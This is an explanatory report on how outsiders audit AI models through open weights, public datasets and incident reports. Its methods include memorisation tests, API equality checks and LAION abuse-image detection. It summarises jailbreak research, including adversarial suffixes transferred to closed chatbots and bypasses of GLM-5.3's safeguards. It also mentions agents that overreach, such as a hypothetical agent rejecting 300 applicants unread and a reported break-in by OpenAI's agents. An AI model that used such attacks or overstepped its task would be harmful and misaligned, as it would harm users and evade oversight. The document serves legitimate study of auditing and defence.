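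Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the open model GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks it had never submitted its code to the grading tool. The institute changed three settings, including whether the model received its earlier reasoning again at each step, and the average rose to 8.34.

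That result fits the other published scores. Z.ai reported about 8.70 and CAISI about 9.8, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese institute allowed only one. Without those scores for comparison, a less careful tester might have published 0.61 and given false reassurance. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it, because an attacker can change the tools and instructions. It also noted that the model's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, so the score is weak evidence of its skill at finding new ones.

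### How much of a book a model has memorised

Copyright owners and AI companies disagree about whether models contain copies of the works used to train them. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this in more than a dozen open-weight models, including several versions of Meta's Llama. The method needs the probability that the model gives to each next token, which anyone can calculate from the weights. It goes roughly like this:

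1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from a book and split it in half.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens and record the probability that it assigns to the book's actual next token.
3. Add that token to the text, record the probability of the following one, and continue to the end of the passage.
4. Multiply the 50 probabilities. The product is the chance that the model, given the first half, would write the second half word for word.
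5. Move a few characters further into the book and repeat until the end.
6. Calculate how much of the book lies in passages whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

Multiplying the token probabilities makes this a demanding test. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the chance of reproducing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it is about 61%. To pass a threshold of 50%, a model has to average nearly 99% per token. Few passages are predictable enough for a model to do this without having learned the wording.

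Reading the probabilities also saves a lot of work. An auditor with only a chatbot would need about 200 attempts on average to see a passage that has a 0.5% chance of appearing, and many more to estimate that chance. With the weights, one calculation gives the exact probability, even for text the model almost never produces.

Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure for a similarly sized Llama model from 2023 was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta, the Llama 3.1 70B figure was 0.13%. These results make it hard to claim either that models memorise everything or that they only learn general patterns. An author with a typical book would probably need a measurement of that book rather than the Harry Potter result.

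The researchers chose the threshold, however, and a lower one would give a larger share. The method also doesn't show where the text came from. A model can learn a famous line from reviews and fan sites, although they are an unlikely source for 42% of a novel. Confirming the source requires access to the training data. Courts have to decide whether memorised text counts as an illegal copy.

### Whether an API serves the advertised model

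Many hosting companies sell access to open-weight models that other companies developed. A host may alter the model to save money, most often by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. It may also add a filter or a watermark, or set the model up incorrectly. Customers see the same model name whether or not the model has changed. If a hospital or an agency chose the model because it had passed a safety test, the test result may not apply to the version they receive.

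Because the weights are public, an outsider can check. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers from a host's API with answers from the original weights. Suppose a tester asks both copies 100 times whether an employer should interview a certain applicant, and allows one-word answers:

| Answer | Original weights | Host's API |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 45 |
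| Maybe | 30 | 30 |
| No | 10 | 25 |

The test measures how often two answers match. Two random answers from the original weights match with probability 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.46. Two from the API match with probability 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355. One answer from each match with probability (0.60 × 0.45) + (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.10 × 0.25) = 0.385. If both copies behaved identically, the first two numbers would add up to twice the third. Here their sum is larger by 0.46 + 0.355 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.045.

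Chance can produce a small gap, so the tester mixes all 200 answers, deals them at random into two piles of 100 and calculates the gap again. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and only about 3% of the shuffles give a gap of 0.045 or more, which is fairly good evidence that the API differs. Longer answers rarely match exactly, so for those the researchers counted how many positions in the two texts contained the same character. They also combined many prompts, so a tester needs only about ten answers to each.

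In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial offerings of four Llama models and found that 11 (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published. If the test raised a false alarm 5% of the time, chance would explain only one or two of these. In trials with deliberate alterations, the test typically detected 77% of them, so some of the other 20 offerings may have differed too. The market has since changed, so 35% is not a good estimate for today's hosts, but it is high enough that a buyer should ask for this check.

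A difference is not necessarily a fault. The test can't show whether the host compressed the weights, used different settings or added a useful filter, and customers might never notice the effect. The result also depends on which version the tester treats as the original. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version. Testers again need to use ordinary accounts, because a dishonest host that recognized them could send only their prompts to the genuine model.

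Outsiders cannot run the same check on a closed model because they have no published original to compare it with. They can still detect that its API has changed since last month.

### Trying out audit methods

Auditors also use open models to develop methods they hope to apply to closed ones, as Goyal, Cen and Ho did with lie detectors. With an open model, they can train a known fault into it, check whether the method finds it, and publish everything others need to repeat the work. It is harder to know whether the method still works on a model whose insides they can't see.

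Attacks on safeguards offer some of the best evidence. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of odd characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, then pasted the strings into closed chatbots. The attack worked on 88% of requests to GPT-3.5, 54% to GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2% to Claude 2. The open models had learned partly from ChatGPT conversations, which may be why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and found that success on one was a poor guide to success on another. An auditor can therefore use an open model to find promising attacks, but has to measure how often they work on the closed product itself.

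Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) adapted the book test for closed products in *Extracting books from production language models*. They couldn't obtain the probabilities, so they asked chatbots to continue the text and counted how much came back nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 77% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 returned 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 96%, but only after the researchers had got round its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4% because it refused to continue. The 4% is a minimum, since the model may have memorised more than it recited. With the probabilities, researchers could tell whether it had memorised little of the book or all of it.

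Open models become better substitutes for closed ones as they catch up. UK AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry found a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. A method that works on an open model is more likely to work on a closed one if the two are nearly equal in ability, though they may still differ in design and training.

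### What the weights leave out

A test of a model's weights leaves out the product's filters, instructions and tools. In its safeguard tests, CAISI accessed the US models through APIs with the companies' filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filter, as someone who downloads it would receive it. This is a reasonable way to study misuse, but some of the gap between the US and Chinese models comes from the filters, and the results don't show how Z.ai's own chatbot would respond. CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on misuse, since users can remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether.

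A regulator that wants to oversee a CV screening tool built on Llama has to obtain the employer's instructions and test the finished tool. The public weights also let the regulator run the same CVs through Llama alone. If a preference for certain names appears in both tests, the model is a likely cause, and the regulator should check other products built on it. If the preference appears only in the finished tool, the regulator should look first at what the employer or vendor added.

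### Copies that nobody can count or recall

A company that runs a private copy may keep its own logs, but a regulator must know the system exists before it can ask for them. It also can't rely on product names to identify the underlying model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in US businesses and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. During the seven-month inquiry, the committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the programming tool Cursor. Their chairmen regard Chinese AI as a strategic threat, but the tracking problem would be the same for a model from Meta.

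An adapted copy of an open model is supposed to behave differently from the original, so a statistical difference between a product and the public weights doesn't prove that the product contains another model.

Faults are hard to correct for the same reason. If a closed model starts giving dangerous medical advice, the provider can replace it for every customer in an afternoon. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but everyone who runs the old one has to install it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each may inherit a fault from the original model, and its maker would have to fix it separately. The count excludes copies on private machines.

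### Does openness help oversight?

Open models let outsiders check developers' claims. According to DeepSeek's figures, its model was two months behind the leaders, but a government laboratory could show that this understated the gap without needing anything from DeepSeek. Checking a closed provider would be much harder if it chose its own evaluators, approved their staff and kept the results on internal models secret. Openness also lets academics and journalists examine problems that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of, and their work can continue if the company closes or stops cooperating.

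Open models can help investigate closed ones. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards on leading US models blocked their use for this work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the open model was GLM-5.2. Investigators who depend on a provider's permission to use a model may be unable to use it when they need it most.

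Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) also argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that danger should be measured by marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that existing research had not shown how large the marginal risk was for most kinds of misuse.

The strongest argument against open models is that their release is permanent. UK AISI accepts the benefits of openness but points out that after publication a developer can no longer monitor use, ban abusers, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, whatever is discovered later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai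 and sells access to a restricted alternative. However, Z.ai accepts the main point that it can't control what people do with the weights.

The marginal risk from open models in hacking has also grown since 2024. UK AISI reported in December that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 so that it can watch for misuse. Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. It gives people whom Anthropic would turn away much more hacking capability than was available to them before.

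Much of the dispute arises because "oversight" can mean testing a model, which openness makes easier, or tracking its use, which openness makes harder. For a model that mainly drafts letters or sorts CVs, the benefit to testing seems to outweigh the harm to tracking, especially as regulators can still require employers and other deployers to keep records. For a model that can break into company networks, being able to stop misuse probably matters more than measuring its hacking ability precisely.

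Regulators could get part of the benefit without publication if the law gave them and approved researchers access to closed weights on secure machines, though other outsiders would still be shut out. Models could also be tested before their weights are released. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and US testers published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which explains that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Neither institute had the authority to make Moonshot, a Beijing company, keep the weights private, even if the tests had revealed something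 far worse.

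## What public datasets allow outsiders to check

Outsiders can discover from a model's weights that it has memorised a novel, but they need the training data to see what it learned from. Public records of real conversations show what people ask chatbots and what answers they get, and shared test sets let many testers compare models on the same questions.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, built LAION-5B so that anyone could train or study image generators. The dataset has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image on the public web. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and did not distribute the images. Stability AI funded the work, and parts of the dataset were used to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

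LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with keywords and image-recognition software. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021. Other people said they had seen disturbing entries, but nobody had measured the problem, partly because it is illegal for most people to search for such images.

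In 2023, someone who had failed to get anyone to act took the matter to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Its chief technologist, David Thiel, began work in September. He described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. By default it accepted about five links a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken some 37 years. Thiel narrowed the search instead:

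1. He took the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be pornographic and sent them to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images, so Stanford never downloaded or viewed them.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to look at such images and could weed out errors.
3. He used the confirmed cases to find images with similar content, relying on numerical descriptions in the dataset, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
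4. He ran images that PhotoDNA had not recognised through a classifier from the child safety group Thorn, then asked the Canadian centre to check the highest-scoring ones.
5. He compared exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a US list of known abuse images.

Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published on 20 December, that he had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. That is about one confirmed image per 5.8 million links, so a random sample of a million links would most likely have contained none. A targeted search like this gives a minimum count but can't establish how common the material is. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he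 had found.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December. It complained in LAION (2024) that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty program first, and an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner.

If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, the public record of changes would have given anyone looking for abuse images a list of them. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. To find the illegal links, it compared its stored fingerprints with Thiel's list and with more than 16 million fingerprints supplied by child protection groups in the UK and Canada. It removed 2,236 links as a result, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. On 30 August 2024 it released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, with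 5.5 billion entries. Researchers must now state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says this figure refutes claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images the child protection groups had already catalogued. Exact fingerprints also miss resized or cropped copies, so Thiel's higher guess could still be right.

Withdrawing the dataset did not change the models trained on it. Thiel thought there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at the end of December 2023 he knew of none that had been taken down. He considered the models more harmful than the dataset because people were using them to make sexual images of real children.

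Thiel suspects that closed image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders can't use PhotoDNA to check without a list of the training images. Prompting a generator, even where the law allows it, would not show which images it was trained on. A company could check its own dataset against the same fingerprints, but outsiders would have to trust that it had checked all of it.

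### Searching trillions of words

A public text dataset can be too large for anyone to know what it contains. Infini-gram, a search engine for such datasets, solves this by sorting the text in advance. Take the text "the dog saw the black dog". The program lists what follows from each word to the end and puts the results in alphabetical order:

| Alphabetical order | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| black dog | 5 |
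| dog | 6 |
| dog saw the black dog | 2 |
| saw the black dog | 3 |
| the black dog | 4 |
| the dog saw the black dog | 1 |

The index, called a suffix array, needs to store only the right-hand column, since the program can look up the words in the original text. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry alphabetically, then repeats this with the half of the list that could contain it. All entries for a phrase are next to each other, so the program can count them from the positions of the first and last. "Dog", for example, has two entries, so it appears twice.

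Each search step halves the list, so about 43 steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 20 milliseconds, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post by infini-gram's developer. The free service had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to connect a model's answers with its training data. Their tool works with the Olmo models from Ai2, a US research institute that publishes its training data. For the largest of these models at the time, it searched 3.2 billion documents. In one example, the model's answer included the statement that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The trace goes like this:

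1. From each token in the answer, the program finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data.
2. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, cut a word in half or continue past the end of a sentence. The Space Needle phrase survives.
3. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length, or 23 runs for a typical answer of 458 tokens.
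4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run. For the Space Needle phrase, it found ten.
5. It merges overlapping results, ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer, and highlights the matching words.

The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds. The user can then open a document, read the passage in context and often follow a link to the original web page. If ten pages gave the wrong year for the fair, an investigator would have a plausible explanation for a wrong answer and could look for other answers with the same fault.

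A match doesn't prove that the model learned the statement from that document, or that the statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists matches for an answer about Celine Dion, including "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from a biography of almost any singer. The tool also misses copying that changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often failed to identify the source of longer pieces of code once someone had renamed the variables.

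Searching a model's training data can also be informative when it turns up few matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an Olmo model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the words that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. This makes it unlikely that the model was reciting moral judgements, though it may still have learned them from text with different wording.

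Researchers can also search public text when they don't know which model wrote something. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes how Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University searched self-published Amazon bestsellers for phrases that appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's copy of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in books with substantial AI writing and 37.2% in books with none. The difference is real but small, and the figure for human authors is also high, so overlap alone is poor evidence that a machine copied the text.

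### Licences and consent

Public training data also lets outsiders check whether developers had permission to use it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. The group's 2023 paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al.), reported that popular dataset-sharing sites listed no licence for over 70% of these datasets and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A company that relied on those listings could break a licence without knowing it.

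The group then examined 14,000 web domains behind three large public training sets in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). Many sites have a file listing which pages automated programs may copy. The study found that restrictions had increased sharply within a year. Sites had fully closed off about 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources in one of the datasets, C4. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of all the text in C4. These figures measure what site owners now want. They don't settle whether earlier copying was legal, and a site's owner may not be the author of the text on it.

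If a training dataset is public, authors can check whether it contains their books. Digi.no's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* (2026) reports that researchers in Oslo found books by 27 Norwegian authors, including Jo Nesbø and Vigdis Hjort, in Books3, a collection that Meta and others used to train language models. The memorisation study by Cooper and colleagues used 200 books from the same collection, according to *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (2026). Authors who suspect that a closed model was trained on their books have no such dataset to search.

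### Models whose training data is public

These checks say most about a model when its developer has published everything it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Several developers outside that group publish much more:

| Model | Developer | Size in parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
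| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | 7 and 32 billion | All 5.9 trillion tokens released |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre | 8 and 70 billion | All datasets available for download, with versions and licences |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | The chipmaker AMD | 16 billion | Data mixtures released for each stage, with the training code |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | 0.9 to 375 billion | Announced as open; release promised for the largest model |

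A regulator should check that the files are available before relying on a developer's claim to have released them. For example, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every K2 Horizon model came with its training data, but the download page for the largest one, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, said that the data and training code "will be released".

Definitions of openness also differ. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents a model trained mostly on public data, plus a German collection under a commercial licence. The model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows a developer to describe data that it can't share. Stricter proposals would require every token to be redistributable. A description of unshared data is of little use to an auditor who wants to search the text.

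Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail the best open-weight models. Fully open models are most useful for finding out how training data affects behaviour. For example, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports the team's finding that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on an Olmo model's social reasoning. A regulator can use such a result to decide what to ask a closed provider, but the provider's data may have had different effects.

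### Public collections of conversations

Training data can't show how people use a finished chatbot. Providers hold the best records, and outsiders mostly rely on two public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT's models, through a page on Hugging Face, to users who agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their chats. The collection has one million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. It includes a coded version of each user's internet address and their approximate location, so researchers can compare use across countries.

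*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also has one million conversations, from about 210,000 IP addresses. They took place between April and August 2023 on a website where people could try and compare 25 language models for free. Users accepted terms that allowed their conversations to be released.

Both sites attracted people who already followed AI closely. Someone who only uses the ChatGPT phone app would probably never have found them. The collections also leave out companies' internal systems and people who would not let strangers read their chats, and they contain little from children who use chatbots for homework or company. WildChat also overrepresents misuse, possibly because it required no account and so attracted people who wanted to make material that would have got them banned from ChatGPT. The researchers' filters marked more than 10% of its user messages as toxic.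 Both collections are too old to show how people use today's agents.

Auditors have still learned things from public chat datasets that a company's totals would hide. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) searched WildChat for personal information and found it in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where a privacy regulator might not think to look. The LMSYS-Chat-1M paper used that dataset's conversations to train moderation filters and to build a safety test from prompts that had got past models' safeguards.

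Estimates of how often something happens need more care. Suppose an auditor grades 1,000 answers from a public collection, and a provider's figures show that its customers ask about different things:

| Topic | Answers graded | Wrong answers | Share of collection | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 600 | 24 (4%) | 60% | 10% |
| Writing | 300 | 30 (10%) | 30% | 50% |
| Health | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10% | 40% |

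The raw error rate is 74 in 1,000, or 7.4%. Weighting each topic by its share of real use gives (0.10 × 4%) + (0.50 × 10%) + (0.40 × 20%) = 13.4%, nearly twice as high. The chatbot looked more accurate in the collection because programmers asked most of the questions.

Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on just 100 health answers, so the margin of error grows from about 1.6 percentage points to 3.6. It also assumes that the health questions in the collection resemble those of ordinary customers. If those customers describe their symptoms less clearly and get wrong answers 30% of the time, the true rate is 17.4%, and weighting by topic would not reveal it. The auditor also needs the provider's figures to calculate the weights. A public collection is therefore better for discovering a problem than for measuring how common it is.

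### When the test questions leak

Researchers publish test sets so that others can repeat a result, find mistakes in the questions and compare models. But once the questions and answers are on the web, a crawler may copy them into training data. A model can then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. If 30% of the questions have leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, it scores 70.5% overall, and a buyer would expect too much of it on new problems.

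Text search can detect some cases where test questions appear in training data. Infini-gram's developer and a student, Hao Xu, built a more compact index and used it to search 46 terabytes of text, including Common Crawl data from the first three months of 2025. Their post, *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, reports heavy contamination of two widely used tests, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. Mathematics and programming tests were relatively clean, but the team expects their contamination to increase. The team publishes monthly updates, and anyone can submit a test for checking.

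Outsiders can search a web archive for leaked test questions, but they can't be sure from the results whether a particular model learned them. Developers may remove known tests before training, and a search might miss questions that were translated or reworded.

Testers can prevent models from memorising test questions by keeping the questions secret. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. CAISI also included non-public tests in its evaluation of DeepSeek's model.

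Secret questions are harder for outsiders to trust because they can't check whether the questions are fair or correctly marked. The questions also stop being secret if the tester sends them to a provider's API and the provider keeps the logs. Small sets give imprecise results. For example, a score of 60% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. A regulator could use a public set for comparison and a larger secret set for its decisions, then publish the secret questions once it has replaced them.

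### What publication costs other people

The people in a dataset often didn't choose to be there. Human Rights Watch (2024) found photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset. LAION said it could confirm private information behind only some of the links the group reported, but removed every one that matched. Publishing the dataset helped those families, because otherwise nobody could have found the photos, but it also made the photos easier for others to find. Conversation records have a similar problem, because WildChat users could agree to publish conversations containing emails from colleagues who had no chance to agree.

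Copyright is a harder obstacle, because publishing training data that includes books means redistributing them. Some projects therefore use only material that they are allowed to share. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, about 242 billion tokens. That is only 4% of the size of Olmo 3's training set, and old books contain little about modern life. The Apertus project excludes material with restrictive licences and removes text collected in earlier crawls if the website's owner later opted out.

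Publishers of open data also face problems that secretive companies avoid. LAION had to withdraw its main product and spend eight months repairing it, while outsiders could not examine closed developers' image collections. Thiel told Hendrix that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with better safeguards but less information about their training data. If publishing a dataset mainly brings lawsuits and bad press, developers will learn not to publish. Requiring large developers to run the same checks whether or not they publish their data would remove part of that disadvantage.

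### Full release or controlled access

Because LAION-5B was fully public, Thiel could follow up an outsider's tip and change his method as he went. Full release is the better choice for old books, licensed text and most test sets that have served their purpose. Releasing private conversations and images of people can do permanent harm, because a publisher can't recall the copies.

Controlled access can be as light as LAION's registration form, which discourages casual misuse but can't stop someone from passing on the files. A secure room gives stronger protection. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets researchers approved by a national authority request non-public data from online platforms. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable access, and they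 want journalists and campaign groups included as well. The AI Act's public summary of training content is no replacement, because nobody can search a summary for a particular book or photo.

A search service would be a workable compromise for closed models. Liu and colleagues note that their tool can work with any model if the company running it has the full training data. The provider could keep the data on its own servers and let approved auditors submit phrases or image fingerprints, while limiting how much surrounding text they see. An author could learn whether a book was in the data, and a child protection group could check for known abuse images, without anyone receiving a copy of the dataset.

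The auditor would still need to check whether the provider had indexed everything. One way is to search the index for long passages that the model reproduces word for word. If the model can reproduce several pages of an obscure novel and the search doesn't find them, the index is probably incomplete.

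## Collecting incident reports and investigating serious cases

Incident reports bring in what neither tests nor datasets can supply: failures that happened in real use, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for. Suppose the recruiter's agent, told to clear a backlog, rejects 300 applicants without opening their CVs. Turning that event into a lesson for others takes six steps:

1. Detect it. A check of the logs might show rejections with no opened files, or several applicants might complain.
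2. Report it. The employer tells the provider and the regulator. The first notice needs little more than the date, the product and the number of people affected.
3. Sort it by severity, so that investigators spend their time on the worst cases.
4. Preserve the records. Someone has to copy the logs, the instructions and the exact model version before engineers repair the agent.
5. Investigate. Investigators work out what happened and why, and rerun the task to check their explanation.
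6. Publish the findings, so that other employers with the same product can look for the same fault.

For the third step, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, rates incidents involving agents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. These scales identify worrying behaviour even when nobody was hurt. A regulator also has to rate the harm, because an honest mistake that denied 300 people an interview would score low on both.

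### Where reports come from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Events visible only in the company's logs, including near misses | Whatever the company didn't look for or would rather keep quiet |
| Complaints | Harm to individuals, even from obscure products | Harm to people who don't know that AI was involved |
| Whistleblowers | Ignored warnings and misleading reports | Events that few employees know about |
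| Press-based databases | Patterns across companies and countries | Confidential or undramatic incidents |
| Compulsory reports | Comparable details from every company covered | Events below the reporting threshold |

Companies have the best records, but a report can bring them fines, lawsuits and bad press. Aviation reduces this problem by giving people a reason to report. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and a US pilot who reports an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. Regulators can also open channels for complaints, as the EU's AI Office has, and these don't need the company's cooperation. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision. Employees often know, but they risk their jobs by speaking out.

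The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects news stories and other public accounts that anyone can submit. Its editors decide which qualify and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and about hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Automatic collection covers more news at lower cost but misclassifies more of it. Both the database and the monitor depend on what journalists choose to cover, so a rise in their counts may reflect more interest in AI as well as more harm.

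### Crash reports for automated driving

The United States already has a public dataset, built from compulsory reports, for one use of AI. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving two kinds of system: driver assistance, which steers and brakes under a person's supervision, and automated driving, which is designed to work without supervision. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that rule, a company could leave out crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact.

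Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it. An amendment in June 2025 gave them five days and removed the requirement to report some less serious crashes. The number of reports could therefore fall after that date even if cars did not become safer.

NHTSA's first data release covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with automated driving. Readers can't tell from these figures which company's cars are safest, because the dataset doesn't include the miles each system drove, and Tesla had far more cars with such systems on the road than most competitors. Tesla's cars also transmit crash data, whereas some manufacturers hear of a crash only if a customer complains. If two companies' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, but one company learns of 90 and the other of 20, the better-informed company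 looks more than four times as dangerous. Two companies may also report the same crash, and some companies withhold the description of what happened as confidential.

The reports are still useful for finding patterns. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after finding four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The four reports couldn't establish a crash rate, but they were enough to justify an investigation.

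A regulator also needs a way to check what companies submit. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, but video of the crash exposed the omission, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. For a chatbot or an agent, the equivalent evidence is usually in the provider's logs.

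### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A regulator with two lists of incidents can estimate the total number of incidents in the same way, by counting how many appear on both lists.

Suppose the regulator's list has 120 incidents, a press database has 80, and 24 appear on both. Together they contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents. The regulator's list includes 24 of the database's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.30 = 400, and 224 incidents are on neither list. In general, the estimate is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared incidents. With only 24 shared incidents, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 280 to 500.

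The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Publicity can easily break that assumption:

| | All incidents | Regulator's list | Press database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Little known | 700 | 70 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 800 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

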